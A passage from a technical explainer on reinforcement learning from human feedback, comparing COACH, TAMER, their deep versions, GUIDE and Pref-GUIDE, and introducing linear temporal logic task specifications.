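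MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH converges to a local optimum if the trainer's feedback, on average, equals Q or the advantage. A local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different policy might be better. More generally, the feedback can be Q minus any amount that depends only on the state. Being equally generous about every action in a cell therefore does not change the average direction of this basic update.

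The condition is hard to meet, because a trainer would have to look inside the agent to know its exact policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, trainers estimate the policy by watching the agent's actions.

### Delay and eligibility traces

The basic update assumes that feedback arrives immediately and concerns a single action. Real-time COACH drops both assumptions. It applies each signal to the action from d steps earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and uses an eligibility trace to give some of the credit to older actions. A trace e is a running record of the changes that would make recent actions more likely:

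e ← λe + ∇π(sₜ₋d, aₜ₋d) / π(sₜ₋d, aₜ₋d)
θ ← θ + α × f × e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the record fades. Feedback affects only the action from d steps ago when λ is 0, and a long stretch of behaviour when λ is close to 1.

The robot in the main study chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The designers set the delay d to 6 steps (0.198 seconds) and gave the robot two traces, one with λ = 0.95 for signals of +1 and −1, and one with λ = 0.9999 for a special signal of +4. A trace halves after ln 0.5 / ln λ steps, which is about 13.5 steps (0.45 seconds) for λ = 0.95 and about 6,930 steps (3.8 minutes) for λ = 0.9999.

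| Time between an action and the feedback, beyond the delay | Weight with λ = 0.95 | Weight with λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 seconds | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 second | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 10 seconds | Almost 0 | 0.97 |
| 2 minutes | Almost 0 | 0.70 |

Much like TAMER's window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the short trace spreads credit over the time the trainer takes to react. The right delay depends on the task and trainer. A later deep-network version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), used a delay of one step, which lasted just over a second. The long trace lets one press reinforce a whole sequence of actions, which TAMER cannot do. It also reinforces any mistakes in the sequence, so the trainer has to choose carefully when to press.

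A trace also changes the agent's objective. On average, the update now credits each action with f + λf′ + λ²f″ + …, where f′ and f″ are the signals for the next two actions. This is a discounted sum of feedback with λ in place of γ. If the feedback is a true advantage, the later terms average to 0 and add only noise. If the trainer is generous, the later terms reward the agent for staying where it gets praise, and the problem of positive circuits returns. The robot's short trace includes only about a second of later feedback, but the long one could in principle make a loop attractive.

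### Three simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues used simulated trainers to compare learning methods without variation between people. The agent started in one bottom corner of a grid eight cells wide and five high, and had to reach the other bottom corner. The reward was +5 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering each of the six cells between the corners. The direct route takes 7 moves and earns a total of −1, while going around those six cells takes 9 moves and earns +5.

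COACH, Q-learning and a simplified version of TAMER each received three kinds of feedback, with 99 runs of every combination. COACH used no trace. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values, used a γ of 0.99. Each episode ended when the learner reached the goal or after 1,000 steps.

| Feedback from the simulated trainer | Q-learning | Simplified TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
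| The task's own rewards | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace |
| +1 for each optimal move, plus the rewards for the goal and the costly cells | Poor because of positive circuits | Best by a small margin | Good |
| The advantage of each move under the learner's current policy | Poor for most of training | Very poor at first | Best |

COACH did poorly on the task's own rewards because, without an eligibility trace, the +5 reward at the goal could affect only the last move. When MacGlashan and colleagues set λ to 0.9, COACH learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning. With advantage feedback, TAMER's median performance matched COACH's after about 10 episodes, but TAMER never reached the goal within 100 episodes in 29 per cent of runs. Q-learning still performed badly after 100 episodes in 14 per cent of runs.

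The comparison supports the argument that a learning algorithm should suit the kind of feedback its trainer gives, but it has weaknesses as a test of TAMER. Knox and Stone's rule moves each prediction towards the latest feedback. The simplified rule used here adds a fraction of the feedback to the old value each time, so it keeps a running total instead of predicting the size of the next signal. The advantage feedback was also exact, because the simulation could read the learner's policy. Finally, the results count steps to the goal, which makes the route through the costly cells look better than the route round them.

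### Training the TurtleBot

The main test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. At each step it could move forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. The only relevant objects were a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The designers converted each image into features that recorded roughly where each colour appeared and how much of it there was, which gave some indication of distance. The trainer could see the robot but not these features.

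One of the authors trained the robot with a Nintendo Wii controller. There were five behaviours, all with the same settings:

| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when far from it and back away when near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when near it and turn away when far | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
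| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder, after learning with the ball as a lure | Learned | Failed |

With COACH, the trainer taught each behaviour in less than two minutes, including the time spent checking that it worked. This is fast for a robot that learns from a camera, but MacGlashan and colleagues present the results as qualitative and report no repeated trials. The trainer had also co-written the paper and used the strategies for which COACH was designed. The study therefore shows what an expert can do with the method, as Knox's work with Nexi did for TAMER, but not how often an ordinary user would succeed.

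The robot's learner also differed from the one in the derivation in that it changed the preference scores for actions directly, without using the gradient of the action probabilities, because this produced a faster response. The convergence argument does not directly cover this variant.

#### Using the ball as a lure

For cylinder navigation, the trainer used lure training, a technique from animal training. An animal first learns to follow an object, and the trainer then uses the object to lead it through a more complicated behaviour. The TurtleBot learned to follow the ball, and the trainer used the ball to guide it to the cylinder. The robot turned to face the cylinder, moved towards it and stopped when it arrived.

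The trainer then sent a single +4. Because of the long trace, this signal strengthened the whole sequence, including the link between those actions and the sight of the cylinder. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. If the session lasted two minutes, the robot's first action would still have had about 70 per cent of its original weight when the +4 arrived. The method therefore relied on the trainer having made the robot behave well for most of that time.

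TAMER could not learn from the lure because it assigned credit only to actions taken less than a second before the feedback. A trainer could instead have praised each turn and movement towards the cylinder separately. The failure therefore does not show that TAMER could not have learned the task another way.

#### How praise made TAMER forget

While learning each of the five behaviours, TAMER tended to lose what it had already learned, so the trainer had to repeat feedback for earlier decisions after teaching a new one. When learning to alternate, for example, it partly forgot how to approach the ball while learning about the cylinder, and later drifted off course on its way to the ball.

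MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simpler task. The robot had to stay still whenever it could see the ball and move forward if it could see only the cylinder. They used many rapid presses, which added up to a strong signal, to teach it to stay still for the ball, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They praised it once for doing so, and it then moved forward.

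Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 2 for moving forward. The trainer then gives a single +1 for staying, and the model moves its prediction 80 per cent of the way towards this label:

5 + 0.8 × (1 − 5) = 1.8

Moving forward now has the higher prediction, so praising the right action has made the robot stop taking it. In COACH, positive feedback makes the latest action more likely, however large earlier signals were.

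Knox and Stone gave recent feedback more influence, which works if the trainer's feedback for all the actions in a state changes together. Here the trainer gave new feedback for only one action, and TAMER compared it with an older prediction, learned when the trainer was more enthusiastic.

### Did the robot need memory to alternate?

Alternating between two objects is like patrolling between the table and the fridge, which an agent cannot learn if it observes only its current cell. The TurtleBot learned to alternate without any record of which object it had visited last, perhaps because of how the trainer taught the task.

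With only the ball present, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball when it was in view and turn away when it was near. The trainer then taught the robot to respond to the cylinder in the same way. When both objects were present, these responses combined into a cycle. The robot reached the ball and turned away until the cylinder came into view. It then approached the cylinder, turned away again and found the ball.

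The direction the robot faced supplied the missing bit. Halfway between the cylinder and the ball, the robot could see whichever object it was moving toward, so the camera images differed between the two legs even though both passed through the same place.

MacGlashan and colleagues did not test this explanation, though the test would be easy. If someone turned the robot round halfway to the cylinder, a robot that remembered its last visit would turn back towards the cylinder, while one that responded only to its camera image would return to the ball. The simple rule would also be unreliable if both objects were in view at once from a distance. Nor could the rule produce a sequence such as two visits to the ball for each visit to the cylinder.

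The eligibility trace records past actions so that feedback can change the policy, but it does not provide this kind of memory, because the policy uses only the current image to choose the next action. The success at alternating is therefore evidence that a trainer can build a cycle out of simple responses when the robot's sensors distinguish the stages of the cycle, but not that COACH can learn history-dependent tasks in general. Wang and colleagues later found that COACH failed on missions defined in temporal logic. The trainer also had to work out a suitable way to divide the task before giving any feedback.

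### The problem with the convergence claim

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward of an action, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage. According to its abstract, COACH can behave sub-optimally under all three. In 2026, Bahrpeyma repeated the more favourable claim that COACH converges if feedback is an advantage.

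The flaw in COACH is that it gives a state visit the same weight at every step. The policy gradient theorem weights a visit at step t by γᵗ. MacGlashan and colleagues derived their update by assuming that the agent visits states in these discounted proportions, but a running agent visits states one after another, without any discounting.

For reward feedback, Shah and colleagues give an example with five states. From the middle, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ and right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. Shah and colleagues say COACH acts as if γ were 1, and therefore goes left whatever the value of γ.

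This is true of COACH with λ = 1. Since λ discounts later feedback, a designer who knew γ could set λ to the same value and get the right choice in this example. This works because the only important decision comes at the first step, where γᵗ is 1. It would not restore the missing weights for later decisions.

#### Whether advantage feedback escapes the problem

The paper is inconsistent about advantage feedback. The abstract lists it among the cases in which COACH can go wrong, but a later section says that COACH should converge, based on MacGlashan and colleagues' argument. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) supports the abstract. It proves that an update without the outer factor γᵗ need not be the gradient of any objective, even with exact action values. In one of its examples, this update leads to the worst possible policy.

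In that example, the agent must use the same probability of choosing a₁ over a₂ in every state. In the first decision, a₁ earns +1 and a₂ earns −1. In the second, a₁ earns −2 and leads to a final reward of +100, while a₂ earns +2 and leads to a final reward of −100. Always choosing a₁ therefore earns 1 − 2 + 100 = 99, and always choosing a₂ earns −99.

When γ is 0, the advantage reflects only the immediate reward. At the first decision, the two rewards differ by 2 in favour of a₁. At the second, they differ by 4 in favour of a₂. COACH's basic update gives both decisions the same weight, so the agent learns always to choose a₂, which has the larger difference in its favour. This is the worst policy by either measure, because it also gets −1 for the first decision. With the factor γᵗ, the second decision would have no weight and the agent would learn to choose a₁. Nota and Thomas set γ to 0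 for simplicity and say that similar examples exist for values of 0.99 or higher in long tasks.

The example depends on the two decisions sharing a parameter. If every state had its own parameters, as in a small table, the missing factor would change how fast the agent learned in each state but would not make it improve in one state at the expense of another. States normally share parameters when an agent describes them by features, as the TurtleBot does, so the proof of convergence fails in the kind of task MacGlashan and colleagues wanted to use COACH for.

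Leaving out the outer factor may still do little harm in practice, especially if the trainer cares about the undiscounted total and γ is close to 1. Nota and Thomas found that none of the eight popular policy-gradient algorithms they examined applied the factor explicitly, yet methods without it often work well. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) attributes the omission to better stability and less variable updates. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update without the factor as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient, with an error of at most a constant times 1 − γ.

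#### Episodic COACH

Shah and colleagues repair the method with a version called episodic COACH, or E-COACH. It counts the steps t since the episode began and multiplies each update by γᵗ. Its trace starts at 0 in each episode and never fades:

e ← e + ∇π(sₜ, aₜ) / π(sₜ, aₜ)
θ ← θ + α × γᵗ × f × e

The single factor γᵗ both weights the decision and discounts the feedback. If the agent gets feedback at step 10, the trace applies it to the action at step 4 with weight γ¹⁰ = γ⁴ × γ⁶. The theorem gives a decision at step 4 the weight γ⁴, and γ⁶ discounts the feedback for arriving six steps later.

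For reward feedback, the discounted sum of feedback after each action estimates Q, so E-COACH follows the gradient of the discounted return. For advantage feedback, the later terms average to 0, leaving the advantage of the action itself. In both cases, if the trainer responds consistently, E-COACH is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is also 0.

The proof for right-or-wrong feedback is less convincing. In the proof, the intended policy earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, the highest possible total, so an agent that maximises feedback will learn that policy. But the policy earns this total only if feedback continues forever. If the episode ends at a goal, the agent may earn more by staying in a positive circuit, alternating between right and wrong moves. Shah and colleagues found that E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback on a 10×10 grid, in ten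 runs of 150 episodes each, so the circuit does not always prevent learning. Still, the guarantee holds in general only if the task is continuing or the agent receives some credit for the time after the goal.

E-COACH would also be awkward on the TurtleBot. With 33-millisecond steps and a γ of 0.99, feedback given 30 seconds into an episode would have a weight of about 0.0001. The trainer would have to restart the episode every few seconds or use a γ much closer to 1. The original COACH has no such limit, so the trainer can correct a behaviour at any time without dividing training into episodes.

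### What the trainer has to estimate

TAMER's trainer has to foresee where an action leads. To judge an advantage, the trainer also has to estimate how well the agent would have done with its usual behaviour. The trainer has to do both at every step, and revise the estimate as the agent learns.

A user study with 280 participants suggests that people find it difficult to judge a change in policy even when they have time to compare. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) showed participants an agent collecting coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's actions, and the system then switched to the nearby policy in a prepared set that best matched the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one.

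Some participants saw both policies on the board where they had given their corrections. When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, only 42.0 per cent of their choices were correct, although the instructions had warned that updates could be harmful. Participants who instead saw the board with the largest difference in score between the two policies were right 72.7 per cent of the time. This shows that people can misjudge an agent's general performance when they see its behaviour in only one familiar situation, which is often all that a COACH trainer sees. The study does not measure the accuracy of good/bad feedback on single actions, because participants compared whole policies and gave corrections.

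An exact advantage also has a size, which depends on γ. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a table. Staying put for one step has an advantage of −0.1 when the robot is one move away, but the loss is less than 0.005 when it is 30 moves away. A trainer with buttons for +1 and −1 will probably press the same button in both places. The sign will be right, and that may be enough to teach the route on a grid with separate parameters for each cell. When situations share features, feedback given in one also affects behaviour in the others, and the relative sizes determine which feedback has more influence.

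A trainer may wrongly approve an action because its harm appears only much later. COACH has no programmed reward or model of the environment, so it cannot detect the error and will make the action more likely each time the trainer praises it.

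## Deep networks and real-time feedback: from Deep TAMER to Pref-GUIDE

TAMER's Tetris agents and COACH's TurtleBot relied on hand-chosen features. A deep neural network, which passes its input through several layers of adjustable weights, can learn its own features from raw images. Researchers built deep versions of TAMER and COACH between 2017 and 2019, which let people train agents on tasks for which nobody had designed features. But the tasks remained short, and the trainer still had to judge what actions would lead to. Later systems restored a programmed reward for the long-term goal and used human feedback to help the agent reach that goal sooner.

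### Deep TAMER: bowling from pixels

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen alone. The player moves a character up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The agent's state was the two latest screen images, 51,200 numbers in total. Learning from inputs of this size normally takes a huge amount of data, but a trainer gives only about 1,000 feedback signals in 15 minutes.

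Warnell and colleagues therefore trained most of the network before any person took part. They used an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each image to 100 numbers and a decoder network is trained to rebuild the image from them. They trained it on game screens from random play. They then kept the encoder fixed and used human feedback to train only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each action.

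Deep TAMER also added a feedback replay buffer, which stores every signal together with the steps it might refer to. The agent learned from each new signal as it arrived, and every 10 steps it learned again from a sample of old ones. Trainers gave a signal about every 25 steps, so 100 steps produced roughly four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback. The agent selected actions the same way as in TAMER.

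Nine people each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine people trained an agent that outplayed them. Deep reinforcement-learning methods that learned from the game's score had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270 after days of training. The original TAMER, with a linear model, failed to learn a useful policy in the same 15 minutes.

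Deep TAMER's results are strong evidence that a person's judgement can replace much of the trial and error in a game with infrequent rewards. It is less clear which change mattered most, because Deep TAMER differs from the linear version in its network, its replay buffer and the way it fits the labels. Warnell and colleagues also tested only one game.

Trainers also need little foresight in Bowling. A game has ten frames, but each throw's result is visible within seconds, and trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell. Their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin. Warnell and colleagues had set the credit window to cover actions 0.2 to 4 seconds before the feedback, which still included the decisive one. When they tried a distribution that gave less weight to actions that far back, the agents learned less well.

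At about 20 steps per second, that window contains 76 steps, and the ball is just rolling in most of them. Replay lets the errors average out over many throws. If the result came a minute after the decision, the window would have to cover about 1,200 steps, and a press would give little information about any one of them. The trainer would then have to judge the throw before seeing the result, as in the original TAMER.

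### Deep COACH: navigation and patrol in Minecraft

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* made similar additions to COACH. The agent saw a 10×10 room in Minecraft with a gold block in the centre, and could move forward or turn left or right. An autoencoder trained on 10,000 images from random behaviour supplied the features, and feedback adjusted two small layers on top.

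Deep COACH's replay buffer stores windows of up to ten steps, each ending with a press. When the agent learns from an old window, its policy has usually changed, so it multiplies each action's contribution by a ratio:

probability of the action under the current policy / its probability when the agent took it

If the agent once turned left with probability 0.5 and would now do so with probability 0.25, the stored turn counts half as much. Within a window, the eligibility trace decays by a factor of λ = 0.35 per step, so an action three steps before the one the trainer was judging keeps only 0.35³, or about 4 per cent, of the weight.

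The designers also rewarded the policy for keeping its action probabilities close to equal. The agent always took the most probable action, so with probabilities of, say, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, one or two button presses were enough to change its choice. The designers wanted this responsiveness because a trainer who sees no effect will become frustrated and give up. Always taking the most probable action makes the method less rigorous, however, because the mathematics behind the update assumes that the agent samples its actions at random.

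Two of the designers did all the training. They taught each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 signals, after slowing the game to a fifth of its normal speed.

| Task | Length | Deep COACH | Deep TAMER | COACH with a linear policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the gold block | At most 200 steps per episode | Reached it consistently after a few episodes | The same, but needed many signals before its behaviour changed | Sometimes never reached it |
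| Walk clockwise round the edge of the room | One run of 500 steps | Learned, with brief lapses | Went round with frequent stops | No regular circuit |

During the lapses, Deep COACH cut across the middle of the room after learning from a few old windows, and it usually recovered within a few updates. Deep TAMER sometimes forgot the patrol permanently. It also got stuck turning left and right because the credit windows of successive presses overlapped, which gave opposite turns the same feedback.

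The designers describe the patrol as history-dependent. They argue that an agent rewarded at each corner would settle in one corner and collect the reward forever. That is an objection to the reward and does not show that the behaviour needs memory. Deep COACH's policy received only the current image, which is enough for the agent to walk forward with the wall on its left and turn right at each corner, completing a clockwise circuit. The direction the agent faces distinguishes the stages of the task, as it did for the TurtleBot that alternated between two objects. Even with more layers, this network could not perform a patrol that changed direction after every third lap, because the current image does not show how many laps the agent has completed.

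A larger network can approximate a more complicated function of its input, but it cannot recover information missing from that input or correct a trainer's misjudgement.

### TAMER+RL: a second source of judgement

A programmed reward can correct some of the trainer's mistakes. In experiments Knox and Stone published in 2010, the agent learned first from a trainer through TAMER and then from the task's programmed reward. The best combinations, which they called TAMER+RL, did better than either TAMER or reinforcement learning alone, both in total reward during learning and in final performance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone later let the trainer give feedback while the agent was already learning from the programmed reward.

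Two of the most successful combinations leave the reward alone and change only how the agent picks actions. In control sharing, the agent sometimes takes the action that TAMER would choose. In action biasing, it adds the predicted feedback to its own estimate of each action's value:

a = argmaxₐ [Q(s, a) + b × Ĥ(s, a)]

Q comes from the programmed reward, and b sets the trainer's influence. When the agent learned from the trainer and the reward at the same time, Knox and Stone made this influence strongest in situations that had recently received feedback and let it fade elsewhere. Bad advice then slows the agent's learning, but the programmed reward eventually determines its behavior. The agent also never adds up human feedback over future steps, so praise cannot raise the value of repeating a loop of actions.

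### GUIDE: continuous ratings as extra reward

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, combined the two signals in a way that Knox and Stone's experiments on planning make look risky. They added the trainer's rating to the task reward at every step:

rₜ = rating + task reward

The agent then used DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, to maximise the discounted sum with γ = 0.99.

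In GUIDE, trainers hovered the mouse pointer over a window on the screen instead of pressing buttons. The pointer's position gave a rating from −1 to +1 at every decision. Because the ratings never stop, GUIDE needs no credit window and shifts them all back by a fixed delay. Zhang and colleagues tried the delay on themselves, then set it to 2 seconds for one task and 1 second for the others.

While the person rates, a separate network learns to predict the ratings from the agent's state and action, much as TAMER's Ĥ does. After 10 minutes the person leaves, and the network's predictions replace the person's ratings for another 10 minutes of training.

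Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE on three tasks. In their version of bowling, the agent decides once per roll where the ball starts and when and how to steer it. In Find Treasure, the agent has up to 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze. It chooses the next place to go, and a built-in planner takes it there. It gets +10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for every step. Hide-and-Seek has the same rewards, but the target is another player that runs away.

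The agent cannot see most of each maze's layout, so it has to know where it has already been. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a map of everything it had seen so far in the episode, so the trainer did not have to convey this information and the network did not have to learn to remember it.

The size of the rewards keeps GUIDE from the worst positive circuits. If the ratings are added to the environment reward unscaled, a top rating of +1 only cancels the −1 for the step. A loop in which every step gets the top rating therefore earns 0, while an agent that gets the same ratings and finds the treasure earns 10. With a step penalty of −0.1 and ratings of +0.5, each step in a loop would earn 0.4. Over 30 decisions, at γ = 0.99, the loop would earn about 10.4, slightly more than the reward for the treasure.

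There is a kind of extra reward that cannot cause this problem. Bahrpeyma reviews the standard result, which is that a fixed bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is any score for states, such as closeness to the goal. The agent gains reward when it moves to a higher-scoring state and loses it when it moves back, so it cannot come out ahead by going in circles. A person's ratings need not take this form, and the guarantee requires Φ to stay fixed. GUIDE relies on a sensible balance of reward values rather than on a proof.

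#### What 50 trainers achieved

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms and told them only to assess the agent's performance. Most earlier studies of live feedback had far fewer trainers, and many had fewer than ten. The comparisons included DDPG without feedback and c-Deep TAMER, their own version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions. They also replaced the ratings with a programmed signal that rewarded exploration until the target came into view, then closeness to it.

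On bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. On the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than DDPG's and up to 50 per cent higher than c-Deep TAMER's. It matched DDPG's performance in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE still led c-Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

Participants also took six short tests of abilities such as reaction time and mental rotation. The 15 with the best results trained better agents, which performed closer to the agents trained with the programmed signal. The strength of the link between test results and agent performance is uncertain, because the paper reports a correlation coefficient of 7.522 and such coefficients cannot exceed 1.

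#### Crediting the person or the task reward

The three comparisons differ in how much they reveal about the source of these gains.

| Comparison in the mazes | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE and DDPG | The ratings and the network that imitates them | GUIDE ahead by up to 30 per cent |
| GUIDE and c-Deep TAMER | The task reward, the planning horizon and the type of rating | GUIDE ahead by up to 50 per cent |
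| GUIDE and the programmed signal | Who or what supplies the step-by-step signal | Programmed signal ahead |

GUIDE's gain over DDPG comes from the human feedback, since both agents used the same algorithm and task reward. Most of the gain probably comes from better exploration. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents uncovered more of the maze per step than DDPG agents, and the difference disappeared as training went on. A reward 30 steps away keeps most of its value at γ = 0.99, so the hard part for DDPG is finding the treasure often enough to learn from it.

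The task reward may not explain all of the gain over c-Deep TAMER, which not only relied on human feedback alone but was also myopic and learned from separate good, neutral and bad signals with a credit window. To isolate the task reward's effect, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to test a GUIDE agent that planned ahead using ratings alone. The programmed signal also worked, which suggests that the agents needed frequent, sensible guidance, and that this need not come from a person if someone can program it.

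On a simpler problem, *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) measured what a task reward achieves on its own. A simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube, with a reward for success and a bonus for getting closer. The arm succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts without help and in all of them with help. But the help came from a program that supplied the action to take, which is far more informative than a rating, and the task took a single short reach.

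### How trainers' standards drift

GUIDE's imitation network relies on a trainer giving similar ratings to similar behaviour. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) tested this on recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers. They used a pretrained image network to map short stretches of behaviour so that similar ones were close together, then coloured each point by its rating. For most trainers, neighbouring points had very different ratings. Ji and Chen also picked out pairs of nearly identical stretches from one trainer's sessions, at least 100 steps apart, and these ratings were very different too. The inconsistency was less obvious in bowling than in the mazes.

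They suspect that trainers praise any exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for the target. This fits the policy-dependent feedback that MacGlashan and colleagues found in their experiment. It also fits the behavior of Deep COACH's trainers, who gave mostly negative signals at the start and almost none once the agent patrolled correctly.

The map alone is not enough to tell rising standards from inattention, or from differences that the image network misses. A later test by Ji and Chen gives better evidence of drift. Agents learned less well when Ji and Chen allowed comparisons between moments at opposite ends of a session, as expected if the standard moves slowly. If the ratings were merely noisy, those comparisons would be as reliable as comparisons between moments a few seconds apart.

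### Pref-GUIDE: from ratings to local preferences

Drift in a trainer's standards can bias a learned reward as well as make it noisier. Suppose a trainer always rates exploring 0.2 higher than standing still, but becomes stricter halfway through. If the agent mostly stands still early on and mostly explores later, exploring can end up with the lower average rating.

| | Early rating | Late rating | Examples (early, late) | Average |
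|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | +0.5 | 0 | 2, 8 | +0.1 |
| Standing still | +0.3 | −0.2 | 8, 2 | +0.2 |

A network that predicts the average rating will give standing still the higher score, although the trainer never preferred it. As the agent improves, the trainer rates more of its good behaviour by the stricter standard.

To fix this, Ji and Chen compare each rating only with others from about the same time. They take a window of ten consecutive ratings, which covers 5 seconds, and form all 45 pairs. In each pair, the stretch with the higher rating counts as preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. In the example, exploring is preferred in every comparison within a window, both early and late.

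Pref-GUIDE then fits a reward model to these preferences with the same exponential formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips. The trainer has no extra work to do, because the pairs come from ratings they have already given.

The conversion removes drift but also discards some information. Adding 1 to every predicted reward leaves every preference unchanged, so the zero point cannot be determined from the comparisons. In an episodic task, the zero point affects whether the agent gains by prolonging an episode. A 5-second window also doesn't directly compare plans for the whole maze, so the long-run goal still has to come from the task reward.

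#### Combining 50 trainers

One trainer's preferences may be poor even after this treatment, so Ji and Chen added a voting version. They trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people and used every model to compare the pairs from everyone's sessions. If 35 of the 50 models rate one stretch higher, its label is about 0.7 instead of 1. They then trained a new reward model on these labels.

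Pref-GUIDE reused GUIDE's saved agents and recorded ratings instead of recruiting new participants. It continued training the agents without further human feedback for 15 minutes on bowling and 50 minutes on each maze.

| Reward model | Ratings from the 15 best scorers | Ratings from all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer's preferences | Better than GUIDE on all three tasks | Slightly worse than GUIDE on Find Treasure |
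| Preferences by vote | Best on all three tasks | Best on all three tasks |

In both mazes, the voting version outperformed the programmed signal, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper limit. Training one model on everyone's pooled preferences worked better on bowling but worse in the mazes, where people's judgements conflicted more.

These comparisons are a good test of how the ratings are treated, because the agents began from the same point and differed mainly in their reward models. They do not show that ten minutes of one person's time is enough to beat an expert's programmed reward, because the vote draws on 50 people, which at ten minutes each is more than eight hours of feedback per maze. The approach makes most sense when many agents will learn the same task, so that those hours of feedback are spread over all of them.

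### Tasks with several stages

The mazes are harder than a 30-cell grid because the agent works from images and cannot see the whole layout, but they are not much longer. Ten ratings cover 5 seconds, so a 15-second episode contains about 30 rated decisions. Each episode has a single goal. Zhang and colleagues describe the tasks as moderately complex.

Some recent robot systems for longer tasks use other kinds of human input. *OHP-RL* (2026) lets a person briefly take over a robot arm and treats each takeover as evidence of what the person prefers, alongside a reward for finishing the task. It worked on three real manipulation tasks, but the paper reports that learning gets harder as tasks get longer. According to *SARM* (2025), methods based on human feedback, including rankings and takeovers, work for simple tasks with one objective but struggle when a task has several stages. This claim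 is an interpretation of earlier work, not a result from an experiment on live ratings.

*RoboLongR* (2026) learns a score for progress from demonstrations whose stages have been marked, then corrects it when failed attempts keep scoring highly. Its score depends on the instruction and on every camera image so far:

R(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ, instruction)

A score based on the whole history can withhold credit for closing a box until the images show that the robot has put something in it. TAMER's Ĥ(s, a) and GUIDE's imitation network can't do this because they don't take the whole history as input. The order of the stages has to come from the demonstrations.

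## Task specifications in temporal logic and reward machines

RoboLongR takes the order of a task's stages from demonstrations. A person who already knows the order can instead write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that computer scientists first used to verify that systems behave correctly over time. Reinforcement-learning researchers later adopted LTL as an alternative to programmed rewards. The person writes a formula once, and the agent learns by trial and error to satisfy it, so nobody has to judge individual moves.

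### Four tasks as formulas

An LTL formula is built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. On the grid, they could be "at the table", "at the chair" and "at the fridge", shortened here to table, chair and fridge. The connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not) combine statements about the same step, and four operators refer to later steps.

| Operator | Name | True at a step if |
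|---|---|---|
| X p | Next | p is true at the next step |
| F p | Eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | Always | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | Until | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, define these operators for an infinite sequence of steps. The definition of "until" matters most, because "eventually" and "always" follow from it:

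p U q is true at step i if q is true at some step j ≥ i, and p is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j
F p = true U p
G p = ¬F ¬p

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Four tasks on the grid then look like this:

| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Go to the table | F table |
| Go to the table without touching the chair on the way | ¬chair U table |
| Go to the table, then to the fridge | F (table ∧ F fridge) |
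| Patrol between the table and the fridge | G (F table ∧ F fridge) |

In the patrol formula, F table means that the robot is at the table now or will visit it later. Putting G in front requires this to be true at every step, so the robot must visit the table infinitely often. The same applies to the fridge.

Small changes to a formula can change the task a lot. Without the G, the robot could stop after visiting each object once, in either order. The formula ¬chair U table lets the robot bump into the chair once it has reached the table, whereas G ¬chair forbids bumping into the chair at any time.

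### An automaton that tracks the patrol

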